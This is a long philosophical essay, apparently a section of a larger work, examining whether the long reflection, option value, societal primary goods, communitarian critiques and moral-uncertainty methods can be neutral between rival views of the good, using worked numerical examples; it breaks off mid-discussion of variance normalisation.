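Defenders of the long reflection often say that settling space without a plan is also a choice. They are right about its effects, because space then goes to whoever gets there first. If societies had expanded into space a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Someone who refuses to stop settlement can't claim to have left the outcome open just because she didn't choose it.

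The two policies need not be equally partisan. An enforcer has to use or threaten force against people who may have harmed nobody, and the case for spending the pause in open-ended debate assumes that argument is a good way to find moral truth, which the believer rejects. But she can still support a pause on claims to the stars because it protects her share until her people are ready. The maximiser can support it because, by her own figures, a fifty-year delay loses almost nothing. People alive today lose little if medical research continues, and the suffering-reducer gets a period in which nobody takes suffering to other planets.

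A short pause on a few irreversible steps could therefore be acceptable to people who don't want to reflect at all. They can accept it without admitting that their own views might be wrong, as long as they believe other people might act on wrong ones. Someone who wants a pause that lasts ten thousand years, covers medicine, or ends only when everyone has been persuaded by argument has to ask much more of them, and would need to defend the moral views that make such a pause look worthwhile.

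## What do keeping options open and pursuing growth assume?

Anyone who supports a pause, even a short one on claims to the stars, expects people to choose better once they know more. MacAskill expects this too when he lists "preserving optionality" among the conditions for viatopia in his essay for Forethought. He also wants a society to build up wealth and knowledge, which it could use for many purposes. People who disagree about ends may also disagree about how much choice, wealth and knowledge they want, even though these look like the safest things to recommend to them.

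### The value of waiting

Option value is the gain people can expect from keeping a choice open until they know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed it in 1974 with environmental decisions in mind. A planner who dams a wild valley can't restore it later, but if she leaves it alone, she can still build the dam next year. If she compares only the average results of building and not building, she will build too often, because she ignores what she might learn in the meantime. This is true even if she doesn't mind taking risks.

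Suppose an irreversible step, such as launching the first settlers, is worth 100 if it turns out well and −40 if it turns out badly, with equal probability. Acting now is worth 30 on average. Suppose also that waiting lowers the value by 5 either way but reveals which outcome would follow. People who wait will act only if the outcome would be good, so waiting is worth half of 100, less 5, which is 45.

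This assumes that whoever decides later will decide well. If they choose rightly only with probability *q*, they gain the 100 with probability *q* in the good case and suffer the −40 with probability 1 − *q* in the bad case. Waiting is then worth

½ × 100*q* − ½ × 40(1 − *q*) − 5 = 70*q* − 25,

which beats acting now only if *q* is more than about 0.79. If *q* is 0.5, waiting is worth only 10.

Here "rightly" means by the standards of whoever does the calculation. The believer thought there was a 30 percent chance that her descendants would be argued out of their faith. Suppose her community could leave now for a planet so remote that nobody would follow and tempt them, and she is unsure only whether the planet can feed them. If she expects faithful descendants to choose rightly and apostates to choose wrongly, her *q* is 0.7. Waiting is then worth 24, so she should leave now. Her neighbours,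 who expect her descendants to be wiser than she is, can use the same formula and conclude that she should wait.

MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who is unsure what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. But the Amish fathers in *Yoder* thought high school would endanger the option that mattered most. Some people also value a choice partly because it is final. A monk who could cancel his vow at any time would not have made the same vow, and a people might want to bind itself to God just as permanently.

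The suffering-reducer has a different reason to doubt option value. People sometimes cite option value to argue for preventing extinction even if we don't know whether the future will be good. If humanity survives, our descendants can still decide not to settle the stars, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. But this argument assumes that they will hold back when they should. Suppose that in half of the possible futures people are kind and settlement goes well, and in the other half they are callous and fill their colonies with miserable workers and animals. The callous people find out exactly what their colonies will be like and go ahead because they don't mind. Waiting then yields 100 or −40, less 5, for an average of 25, which is worse than acting at once because nobody uses the option to refrain.

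With the suffering-reducer's own values, waiting looks even less attractive. If she values the good outcome at 10 and the bad one at −100, then even with perfect later deciders, waiting is worth 0 to her (half of 10, minus 5), the same as a permanent ban on settlement. If the later deciders wrongly went ahead in one out of ten bad cases, waiting would be worth −5, and she would prefer the ban. The maximiser would regard that ban as a disastrous lock-in.

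A defender can reply that we have no more reason to trust ourselves than to trust our successors. This is a good answer to someone who wants to launch now on her own judgment, but it is less reassuring to the suffering-reducer, who wants nobody to launch. MacAskill's own answer is to improve the deciders by cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values. That would probably raise *q* by his standards, though the believer might expect it to lower *q* by hers.

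### How many options are there?

Kelly says that progress gives people more options, and MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible. Both need some way to tell which of two sets of options is larger. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking sets by the freedom they offer:

1. All sets with just one option offer equal freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
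2. Two different options together offer more freedom than either alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

Each sounds reasonable. Together they imply that we must rank sets by counting their options, a principle that Pattanaik and Xu themselves call naive.

Three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, show why. The sets {*a*} and {*b*} offer equal freedom because neither offers a choice. If we add *c* to both, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} must also be equal. Repeating this step shows that all pairs are equal, then all triples, and so on. But {*a*, *b*} offers more freedom than {*a*}, so if we add *c* to both, {*a*, *b*, *c*} must offer more than {*a*, *c*}. Since all triples are equal and all pairs are equal, every triple offers more freedom than every pair. By the same reasoning, larger sets always offer more freedom than smaller ones.

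By this measure, a woman who may run the blackjack, roulette or poker table at one casino has more freedom than a woman who may enter a convent or train as a surgeon. The main fault is in the axiom about adding options. A woman who can only run the blackjack table and a woman who can only enter the convent have equal freedom, because neither has a choice. If both may now run the roulette table as well, they are still equally free under the axiom, although only the second can now choose between different ways of life. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) reports in *Freedom of choice* that Pattanaik and Xu recognised that their axiom ignores how similar the options are.

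One of the two alternatives to simple counting that Klemisch-Ahlert explores gives each option a weight, so that a life of starvation under tyranny adds less to a person's freedom than a life with enough food and basic liberties. Somebody then has to choose the weights. The believer would give great weight to the chance to live in a united religious town, and Kelly might give more to new occupations. Klemisch-Ahlert proves that all possible positive weights rank two sets of options the same way only when one set contains every option in the other.

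That is about as neutral as a measure of options can be, but it rarely gives an answer, because growth usually removes some options while adding others. A village may gain a road, a hospital and two hundred kinds of job, and lose the chance to live in a community where everyone stays. Neither the old set of options nor the new one contains the other, so we can't say which is larger without weighting the options.

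Klemisch-Ahlert's other idea is to measure the range of options. If a town offers jobs of 20 and 60 hours a week, a 40-hour job adds no freedom by this measure because it lies between the two, even if it is the job most people want. Range can also conflict with number. A town with jobs of 20 and 60 hours offers a wider range but fewer options than a town with jobs of 30, 40 and 50 hours. Klemisch-Ahlert considers putting number first, putting range first, or ranking one set above another only when the two criteria don't conflict.

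Other economists would count an option only if some reasonable person would choose it over everything else available. Like Rawls's consensus, this requires a filter for reasonableness, and it can produce a contradiction. Suppose every reasonable person prefers bread to a stone. A choice between them offers more freedom than a stone alone, because people would choose the bread. A stone alone offers as much freedom as bread alone, because neither gives people a choice. Bread alone offers as much freedom as the choice between them, because no reasonable person would take the stone. It follows that the choice between bread and a stone offers more freedom than itself.

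We can still make obvious comparisons. Extinction removes almost every option we care about, and a regime that can never be overthrown removes many. But outside such extreme cases, a planner who claims to have increased people's options has usually decided which options matter.

### Goods for any society

MacAskill also recommends what he calls societal primary goods, things that would benefit a society whatever futures its people aim for. He models the idea on Rawls's primary goods, which rational people are supposed to want whatever else they want. According to *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Kis 2002), Rawls counts health, vigour, intelligence and imagination as natural primary goods. His social primary goods include income and wealth, basic rights and freedoms, access to opportunities and positions of power, and the social conditions people need to respect themselves. MacAskill offers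 his own list as provisional.

| Societal primary good | Closest item in Rawls | Who might not want more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Income and wealth | People who think simplicity is part of a good life |
| Scientific knowledge and technological capability | Intelligence | People who think humans shouldn't have certain powers |
| Coordination to avoid war and other wasteful competition | None | Conquerors who expect to win |
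| The ability to gain from trade | Income and wealth | A community that wants to depend only on itself |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Health, loosely | Some suffering-reducers, if the only catastrophe at issue is painless extinction |

The two lists have different purposes. Rawls uses primary goods to compare people's shares and find out who is worst off, whereas MacAskill's list doesn't mention shares. A country where ten families own all the robots could have everything on MacAskill's list. His list also leaves out rights and liberties, though several of his further conditions for viatopia would probably require them.

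MacAskill also doesn't rank the goals on his list, though he faulted protopia for giving people no way to rank urgent problems. His list includes both abundance and low catastrophic risk, so people can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI for its cures or slow it down for safety. Kis discusses a similar difficulty in Rawls, who reduces it by strictly ranking his principles of justice. Under that ranking, for example, a society can't give up basic liberties for more equal opportunity, or equal opportunity for a more equal distribution of wealth. MacAskill could adopt a ranking too, perhaps with safety first, but the old and the sick would have reason to object if it delayed cures.

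### Rawls's critics and his reply

In Rawls's theory, people choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own conception of the good. Each tries to obtain as many primary goods as possible. As Kis points out, this makes sense only if nobody turns out to hold a conception of the good that conflicts with having more of these goods and matters more to her than they do.

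In 1973 the philosophers Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel both denied this. Adrian Piper summarises their objections in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Schwartz argued that choosers who prefer more primary goods to fewer would create a society based on a preference for more wealth, and that a person who then discovered she was a socialist could not accept it. Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic aims over those that depend on relations between people. When the veil of ignorance is lifted, some people might find themselves committed to institutions that violate their deepest convictions.

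A woman who wants to live on a commune can usually find a use for money, such as giving it to the commune, but she can't use it to buy a society in which nobody competes for money. Similarly, someone with austere ideals can refuse his own share of the wealth, but his children will still grow up among advertisements and rich neighbours.

Rawls replied in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) that his choice procedure has to be fair to persons, not to conceptions of the good. He takes free and equal persons to have a fundamental interest in being able to form and revise their aims, which primary goods serve. He also denied that wanting wealth, in his sense, commits anybody to individualism, since churches and other associations can hold wealth in common. People may form whatever communities they like within just institutions, though some ways of life will still die out. Rawls (1999) notes in the revised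 edition of *A Theory of Justice* that people who turn out not to want more primary goods don't have to accept them.

This defends the theory reasonably well as an account of justice between citizens, though *Primary Goods and Promoting Individualism* (2015), an article from the University of Tehran, repeats the charge. The reply also rests on a particular ideal of the person. The philosopher Allen Buchanan tried to support that ideal using only rationality. In a 1975 article that Kis discusses, he argued that conceptions of the good are as fallible as scientific theories, so a rational person will want free speech to discover her mistakes and wealth to act on whatever she comes to believe.

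Kis answers with the example of an ascetic who thinks that, with so much misery in the world, he should work hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence, though he admits he might one day become a hedonist. Suppose he earns $40,000, lives on $10,000, and follows Buchanan's advice by saving $5,000 a year in case he changes his mind. The poor then receive $25,000 from him instead of $30,000, and he fails to live by the view he actually holds. Kis also imagines an old-fashioned conservative who agrees that he could be wrong but thinks that public debate destroys traditions. He would keep criticism possible by giving freedom of thought to a few discreet wise people and censoring everyone else. Both men accept that they could be wrong, but neither wants as much as possible of everything Buchanan recommends.

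Rawls's reply is less convincing when the goods belong to a whole society. A person can turn down her share of income, but she can't opt out of living in a society that knows how to make new pathogens or build minds. Later generations can't simply decide to forget what their ancestors discovered. A society could avoid acquiring some kinds of knowledge, but only by stopping researchers who want to pursue them.

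MacAskill also can't say that he is being fair to persons instead of conceptions without changing his claim. He says that societal primary goods are beneficial whatever futures people aim at, which is a claim about all their aims. He could say instead that these goods benefit any society that wants to keep examining and revising its aims. This is more plausible and fits the purpose of viatopia, but the believer doesn't want her society to keep examining and revising God's law.

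Piper observes that the objections to Rawls treat the choosers as real people who later have to live with their choice. A follower of Rawls might answer that the choosers are imaginary, so nobody feels betrayed when the veil is lifted. That answer doesn't work for MacAskill's societies, which would actually have to live with their choices. A society might spend a century accumulating wealth and machines, and then conclude that God had wanted it to live simply.

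### Does improvement require growth?

If Kelly's improvement of one or two percent a year continued for a thousand years, it would compound to a factor of about 21,000 at 1 percent and about 400 million at 2 percent. People couldn't make 400 million times as much steel on Earth. Improvement at that rate would have to come from things that need little material, such as medical knowledge or music, or from resources in space. Kelly counts options, not tonnes of steel, so he doesn't have to recommend material growth. But most of his examples of new options depend on new technology, and he gives no point at which people have enough.

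In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill defended what he called the stationary state, in which capital and population no longer grow. Earlier economists had mostly dreaded it. Mill thought it would on the whole be an improvement, because rich countries needed a better distribution of wealth more than additional wealth. He thought people could keep improving morally and culturally, and might do it better if they stopped struggling to get ahead of one another. He also thought people need solitude, and he disliked the idea of a world with no wild land left. So a person can favour gradual improvement and oppose economic growth. Mill's position isn't neutral either, since someone who enjoys competition and crowded cities would dislike his stationary state.

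Later critics of growth put more emphasis on physical limits. The economist Herman Daly proposed a steady-state economy, in which the population and the stock of goods stay constant and are maintained with as little material and energy as possible. Degrowth economists want rich countries to be the first to reduce their use of energy and materials, under a plan that protects people's welfare. If growth at the present rate would ruin the climate, people with almost any outlook have a reason to slow it, so that argument can have neutrality of justification. The argument from physical limits would be weaker, though, if clean energy became cheap or people could mine asteroids. Many advocates of degrowth also argue that people would live better with less work and less shopping, which may be true but is a conception of the good.

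Religious ideals of sufficiency go further. A saying in the Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic teachings, defines a rich person as one who is happy with what he has. In "Buddhist Economics" (1966), the economist E. F. Schumacher described the aim of such an economics as the most well-being with the least consumption. In his encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015), Pope Francis accepted lower growth in some parts of the world so that others could grow in a healthy way. In many such traditions, excess wealth harms its owner by making him greedy or distracting him from God. Someone who believes this won't be satisfied to hear that extra wealth is optional, because having it available is a temptation, like a bottle on a recovering alcoholic's desk.

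A ban on growth would not suit the believer. To keep the population constant, Daly supported requiring parents to hold tradable licences to have children. The believer's people might happily live without cars, but they want large families. The maximiser would object even more strongly, since a constant population on one planet is nearly the opposite of what she wants. A steady state that lasted a thousand years would need an authority to enforce limits on births and materials, and most people would find some of those limits oppressive.

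One compromise is to let each community choose its own rate of growth. This works for many comforts, since one town can do without air conditioning while its neighbour installs it, but it works less well where communities trade. Kis describes how a market can destroy a system of mutual help although nobody wants it to. Suppose that each year, in a village of ten households, eight have a surplus of one sack of grain and the other two each need four. By custom, the eight give their surplus to the two. If one household sells its sack, the others can still give seven, which is nearly enough. But if all eight sell, each thinking it is an exception, the two must borrow. They then have to repay the loans in their good years and have nothing to give when others are in need. The village may have more money, but it has lost its system of mutual help without its members ever voting to abandon it. The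 example shows that communities can lose something they value through gains from trade, which MacAskill lists as a benefit for any society, though Kis doesn't think it proves that the old system was better.

More people could accept the case for societal primary goods if we read these goods as a minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls wants everyone to have a guaranteed minimum of all-purpose means. When he discusses justice between generations, he says that a good society doesn't require great wealth, which can even become a hindrance. The believer, the suffering-reducer and Mill could all want enough food and medicine, and enough knowledge to deflect an asteroid. The maximiser could accept that minimum as a start, but she wants as many flourishing lives as the universe can support, and no amount of wealth would be enough for that.

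## Is individual choice the right measure of a good future?

Kelly counts the options people have, Nozick asks whether anyone would rather live elsewhere, and Rawls wants everyone to have the means to pursue their own aims. All three judge a society by what it lets individuals choose. In the 1980s several philosophers, whom others labelled communitarians, argued that this overlooks how people come to have their aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* explains that they were reacting mainly to Rawls and never worked out a full alternative to liberalism. Writers in Confucian, African and Andean traditions have said more about what a good society would look like.

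### Where the ability to choose comes from

Charles Taylor, who defended Quebec's school policy, wrote his essay "Atomism" against Nozick, who starts from individuals with rights and thinks they owe their society nothing they haven't agreed to. Taylor argues that anyone who bases rights on the human ability to choose has already accepted more than this:

1. People have a right to freedom because the ability to choose one's own way of life is valuable.
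2. If this ability is valuable, we ought to develop it in ourselves and in others.
3. Most people can develop it only in a society with the right institutions and habits of thought.
4. So we ought to belong to such a society and help sustain it, whether or not we ever agreed to.

Nozick could reject the second step, since he thinks rights limit what we may do to people and aren't goals to promote. Even someone who accepts it might support good schools and courts by sending money from another country, without belonging to the society that runs them. But if the argument works, the minimal state does too little to produce the free people it is supposed to protect.

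Taylor's argument doesn't help the believer, however. On his account, people are obliged to sustain societies that teach them to choose, and that obligation doesn't extend to the believer's community, which teaches obedience. The argument still treats choice as what matters most.

Taylor's claim about irreducibly social goods is more radical. *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba, 2010) contrasts these with ordinary public goods such as national defence. An army protects everyone at once, but it is good only because each resident is safer. Taylor thinks language and culture are different. A sentence has meaning only because it belongs to a language, and the language is more than all the sentences people have spoken. Similarly, a culture makes it possible for an act to count as generous or shameful. Taylor concludes that if we value such acts, we must also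 value the culture, and that we can't divide its value into benefits to separate people.

He seems right about what a language is, but its value could still lie in what it does for its speakers. Suppose the last speakers of a language happily switch to another, and nobody then or later misses the old one. Some people will feel that the world has lost something, and others will not. Keba defends the second, individualist kind of view, at least for personal identity.

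### Who is doing the choosing?

Michael Sandel objects to the idea that a person is separate from all her aims and chooses among them. On this view, as the Mises Review quotes him, there is "always a distinction between the values I have and the person I am." Sandel replies that we know ourselves as members of a particular family, people or faith, and that we mostly did not choose these ties. If such a tie is part of who someone is, she can't set it aside to ask whether she would prefer life without it, because the person asking would no longer be quite the same.

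Nozick's test of utopia has a problem when people's choices change their values. For example, a young woman might come to value life in her strict community at 9 and life outside at 3 if she stays, but the reverse if she leaves. She would be glad of her decision either way, so we can't use her later contentment to judge which life would be better for her.

Sandel also thinks that treating faith as a choice misdescribes it. In his lecture *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic* (1997), he cites Justice Stevens, who wrote in a 1985 opinion that religious beliefs worthy of respect come from "free and voluntary choice." The believer thinks God commands her to keep the Sabbath, but an employer who gives Saturdays off to whoever asks first treats her like a colleague who wants to play golf. In a remark reproduced in Quotewise's *Michael Sandel*, he says that freedom of conscience is a right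 to perform a duty rather than to make a choice.

Philosophers are still arguing about this. Barman and Panda (2025), in *Reassessing the Self*, defend Rawls against Sandel.

Alasdair MacIntyre gives a different reason why people may choose badly between ways of life. In *After Virtue* (1981), he describes a child who learns chess because an adult pays her in sweets. As long as she wants only sweets, she has every reason to cheat. If she later comes to enjoy the skill and imagination that chess requires, cheating would defeat her purpose. MacIntyre uses the term "practices" for activities like chess, farming and medicine. Each has goods that people can get only by taking part and recognise only with experience, so a beginner has to accept its standards before she can judge them.

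If communities are like this, Nozick's filter may remove good ones, because newcomers leave before they understand what they are giving up. But the leaders of a cruel sect could use the same argument about everyone who leaves. We would need other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

MacIntyre also holds that people reason about the good from within a tradition, whose members can discover its failures and learn from rival traditions. He could therefore accept a long reflection, but not the idea that its organisers could judge arguments from a standpoint outside every tradition.

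### Three other pictures of a good society

Chan, in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), argues for liberal democratic institutions shaped by a Confucian view of the good. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, this view gives a central place to virtues such as benevolence, righteousness, public spirit and readiness to defer to authority. A good society helps people acquire these virtues and live well in their relationships. Rights are a fallback for when relationships fail, much as a couple may need divorce law although nobody marries in order to use it. Chan's view is a form of perfectionism, which allows political institutions to promote some ways of life because they are better. He would reject a common authority that refuses to judge how people live, but he need not forbid people to leave.

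The Chinese thinker Jiang Qing is more ambitious. He wants a legislature with a House of Exemplary Persons and a House of Cultural Continuity alongside a democratic house. He would presumably not leave a long reflection to open debate among equals.

In "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz builds a moral theory on ideas associated with ubuntu, a southern African word for humaneness. A common saying explains ubuntu as becoming a person through other persons. Metz proposes that acts are right when they create harmony and reduce discord. People are in harmony when they see themselves as a "we" with a shared way of life and care about one another's welfare. Metz starts from judgments that he thinks are more common in Africa than in the West, such as that it is wrong to decide policy over dissent instead of seeking consensus, or to make retribution the main aim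 of criminal justice instead of reconciliation.

A person with this view could accept that communities differ but would object to how the framework handles quarrels. If the two sides in a dispute move to separate towns, she sees a relationship that nobody repaired, whereas Nozick sees people finding communities that suit them better.

Ecuador wrote the idea of buen vivir, Spanish for "good living", into its constitution in 2008. In Kichwa it is called *sumak kawsay*, which the Indigenous leader Luis Macas translates as life in its fullness. The economist Alberto Acosta, who presided over the assembly that drafted the constitution, presents buen vivir as an alternative to development, which he thinks measures countries by their progress along a single path. In buen vivir, a good society lives in harmony with nature, and its community includes rivers, mountains and animals as well as people.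 The constitution therefore gives nature rights that anyone may ask the authorities to enforce.

This view is hard to reconcile with any plan that divides land among communities to use as they please. A town upstream may have chosen its mine freely, but the river belongs to a larger community that never agreed to the mine. People who hold this view would also reject a long reflection that assumed the stars were resources and debated only who should get them.

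### Can a Confucian town have Confucian duties?

A defender of voluntary communities can reply that the framework doesn't require anyone to value choice. Confucians may found a Confucian town, and people who seek harmony may live with others who seek it too.

Care for elderly parents is a good test of this answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in East Asian societies influenced by Confucianism widely regard it as a profound duty, which only exceptional circumstances excuse. Mainland China, Japan and Singapore require children to support their parents financially, while Korea and Hong Kong rely more on tax breaks and housing benefits. Suppose a Confucian town adopts a legal requirement, and an elderly couple there need $12,000 a year from their two grown children. Each child owes $6,000. If the son moves to a town with no such law and his duty ends at the border,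 his sister owes the full $12,000 and has more reason to leave than he did. (As Okin's argument would suggest, she may also find it harder to go.)

Critics say that a duty the son can end by moving is not the duty the town wanted to preserve. He owes his parents care because he is their son, whereas members of a tennis club owe fees only while they belong. *Charles Taylor's Langue Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's Networks of Giving and Receiving* quotes MacIntyre's view that what we must give may be "quite disproportionate" to what we have received. The town can't treat the son's duty as an ordinary contract either, since he was a baby when his parents began caring for him and couldn't have agreed to one.

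This rejoinder is too hasty. The framework lets him leave without punishment, but that doesn't imply he owes his parents nothing. Few courts would make anyone visit a sick friend, yet most people don't think such visits are morally optional. Besides, a court could make children feed their parents, but it couldn't make them feel the reverence that Confucius wanted. In the *Analects* he complains that people think they are good children if they feed their parents, though they feed their dogs and horses too.

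However, the freedom to leave may change the duty over time. If each child has a 30 percent chance of leaving, independently of the others, a couple with one child has a 30 percent chance of being left alone, and a couple with two has a 9 percent chance. Prudent parents will save or buy insurance. Once most of them have done so, they will need their children less, and the next generation may think of care as a kindness rather than a duty. The town's way of life could then become much like its neighbours', even if its moral teaching stayed the same.

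The common authority could prevent some of this by collecting $6,000 a year from the son wherever he lives. Alexander's UniGov would do something similar to people who used a town's good schools and then moved away. But those people chose as adults to settle there, whereas the son never chose his town. Making him pay would impose the town's view of the family on someone who has rejected it. If the authority doesn't make him pay, his sister and parents bear the cost of his leaving.

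A town also can't create all the conditions for family care by itself. Adult children need jobs near their parents and employers who will give them time off, and a town that requires generous leave may lose employers to towns that don't. Sandel gives a similar example from the United States. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, wanted to let manufacturers set minimum retail prices for their goods. Gillette razors would have cost more, but small druggists could have survived competition from chain stores. Brandeis thought democracy needed many independent business owners who were used to making their own judgments. A shopper can't secure a country of independent shopkeepers just by choosing which razor to buy.

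A defender of individual choice can answer that she has no right to decide where other people shop. That may be true, but then he is defending their freedom to choose, and he can't use that to show that they wanted the kind of country their choices produced.

### Are any attachments beyond question?

Kymlicka agrees with communitarians that people find their options in a culture they didn't choose, and he doesn't ask people to examine every attachment. He insists only that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination." A wife whose community expects her to obey her husband should be able to ask whether that is what being a good wife means.

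Communitarians can reply that some ties are too deep to give up. A person may be unable to stop loving her mother, or to stop being Inuit, without serious psychological harm. But this gives the state no reason to take away the right to reconsider such ties, because people who can't imagine using that right don't have to. According to the encyclopedia, the debate about the self seems somewhat misconceived. Liberals never needed to show that people can revise all their aims, since rights also bring security and political stability.

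Kymlicka's reply therefore works well against Sandel but less well against the complaint about the Confucian town, because the son's right to reconsider affects his sister and parents even if they never use their own.

In *Notes to Communitarianism*, Bell (2024) suggests that freedom is arguably only a means, while ties to family, friends, nation and religion are often what people really care about. This underrates freedom, because a friend who isn't allowed to leave may not be much of a friend, and many religious people think forced faith is worthless. But a person's relationship with her mother can matter even though she didn't choose it, so freedom isn't part of every valuable tie in the same way.

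It seems better to defend exit on the more modest ground that others have no right to hold people who want to leave. This defence doesn't treat what people choose as the measure of what is good. Its defenders would have to give up Nozick's argument that a stable community must be a utopia for its members, but they would keep the protection against being trapped, which matters most to someone who wants to leave.

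### Who speaks for a tradition?

In the 1990s several Asian governments cited communal values to resist criticism of their human rights records. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, said that Asians preferred a society that put its interests above the individual's. Sen (1997) answers in *Human Rights and Asian Values* that no single set of values distinguishes Asia, where about 60 percent of the world's people lived.

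Sen finds disagreement even within the tradition that these governments most often cited. Confucius advises those who serve a prince to tell him the truth even if it offends him. When a governor praises a man who reported his own father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replies that in his country fathers and sons cover up for each other. Here loyalty to family conflicts with obedience to the state, which Lee's supporters wanted to combine.

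In India in the third century BC, the emperor Ashoka used carved inscriptions to tell people to respect other sects. In the 1590s, the emperor Akbar decreed that anyone could adopt any religion, but he also ordered that a young Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover be returned to her father.

Sen distinguishes the claim that freedom is valuable from the claim that everyone should have it equally. Aristotle praised freedom but excluded women and slaves, and the Indian writer Kautilya protected the freedom of the upper classes while accepting slavery. So the combination of the two claims is recent in Europe as well as Asia.

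This is good evidence against a government's claim that its people have no tradition of dissent. But it doesn't show that a Confucian who values deference has misunderstood Confucianism, since traditions that contain arguments for freedom also contain arguments against it. Sen's case for political rights is stronger where it depends less on the history of these traditions. He says that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, and people in almost any tradition want to avoid famine.

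His evidence also raises a practical problem for an archipelago of traditions, since it isn't obvious which town people with two traditions should join. An almanac he consulted counted 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists among 124 million Japanese, so at least 81 million people must have been counted as both.

The other traditions also face disputes about authority. The philosopher Mogobe Ramose objected that Metz's search for one basic principle was foreign to African thought. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa's government named its national plan after buen vivir, but in 2013 it approved oil drilling in Yasuní National Park. In 2023, about 59 percent of the country's voters chose to stop the drilling, though most voters in Orellana, the province where it took place, wanted it to continue.

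An outsider who wants to respect a tradition has to take a side in its internal disputes before she knows what respecting it would involve. If she settles them by asking every member of the community and counting the answers, she treats individual judgment as decisive, which some traditions reject. If she asks the elders instead, she accepts the view of those who think elders should decide.

### Not neutral either

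Chan tries to reduce the conflict by defending moderate perfectionism, as Mang calls it in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*. On this view, officials may rely on separate judgments about the good life that are plausible and widely shared, but not on a complete moral doctrine. They don't force anyone to live in a particular way. They might subsidise housing near elderly parents because deep personal relationships are part of a good life.

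This would disturb fewer people than Jiang's legislature, but it still favors some views of the good life over others. Mang suggests that a life with no deep relationships is very likely "lonely, boring, and inauthentic", but a hermit who lives alone to be closer to God would disagree. The philosopher Collis Tahzib objects more generally that people can reasonably reject any such judgment, and that it would be very hard to show that all reasonable people accept one.

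The believer has particular reason to be careful about her communitarian allies. In 1940 the US Supreme Court allowed a public school to expel two Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag. Justice Frankfurter said that states could require the salute to build the shared feeling on which liberty depends. The Court reversed itself three years later, ruling that officials may not prescribe what people must believe. The later ruling would protect the believer's children if they went to that school. Sandel uses these cases to illustrate a shift from forming citizens to protecting their choices, and he regards the wider shift as a loss. Dagger (1999) warns in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self* that Sandel threatens liberal principles he relies on.

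The suffering-reducer would welcome Metz's view that animals have some moral standing because humans can care for them and share a life with them. She would like buen vivir less, since a healthy forest contains many animals that starve or are eaten alive. The maximiser wants to turn lifeless planets into homes for billions of people, but someone who thinks mountains belong to the community may want to leave the mountains of Mars alone.

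## Are methods for moral uncertainty a neutral fallback?

A planner who can find no neutral framework or measure could instead treat the believer's view, the maximiser's and all the others as hypotheses about what matters, estimate how likely each is to be right, and give the likelier ones more influence on the plan. She would have to say how confident she is in each view, but not declare any of them superior. Not knowing which moral view is right is called moral uncertainty. Some early Catholic theologians discussed how to act under it, but philosophers have done so for only a few decades. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, intend one method for acting under moral uncertainty as a "value-neutral crucible" for compromise.

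### The main methods

Under the simplest method, My Favourite Theory, you follow the moral theory in which you have the highest credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1). Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. Many people do something similar when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and act accordingly.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. You multiply each theory's score for an option by your credence in the theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. This requires the theories' scores to be in a common unit. If they aren't, you can rescale them so that every theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread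 around their average. This variance normalisation is meant to give equal influence to theories in which you have equal credence.

The moral parliament replaces the calculation with an imagined debate. Bostrom (2009) presented it as "a kind of metaphor", in which each theory sends delegates in proportion to your credence in it. Newberry and Ord add voting rules. The delegates bargain in the belief that an option with 10 percent of the votes will have a 10 percent chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes simply wins, which prevents an almost universally disliked option from winning by luck. (Real politicians would see through this after a few votes, but imaginary ones can stay ignorant forever.)

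Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula that economists apply to negotiations, the Nash bargaining solution. Let *uᵢ* be an option's score under theory *i*, *dᵢ* the score of whatever happens without a deal, and *pᵢ* your credence in the theory. You then choose the option with the largest product

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … ,

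leaving out any option that some theory ranks below having no deal. The formula needs no common unit, because doubling all of one theory's scores multiplies every option's product by the same amount.

### One decision, several answers

Suppose the planner must choose between expanding into space immediately, dividing space among separate communities, and pausing. She has some credence in each of three moral theories. Theory 1 is close to the maximiser's view, theory 2 favours caution, and theory 3 gives enormous weight to the suffering that settlers might spread.

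| | Credence | Expand | Communities | Pause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Theory 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Theory 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Theory 1 is her favourite, so under My Favourite Theory she should expand. If she takes the scores at face value, a pause has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 23, compared with 7.6 for communities and 5 for expansion.

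She equalises the variances by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which is about 4.2 for theories 1 and 2 and about 45 for theory 3. Communities now come first with about 1.38, followed by expansion with 1.19 and a pause with 1.16.

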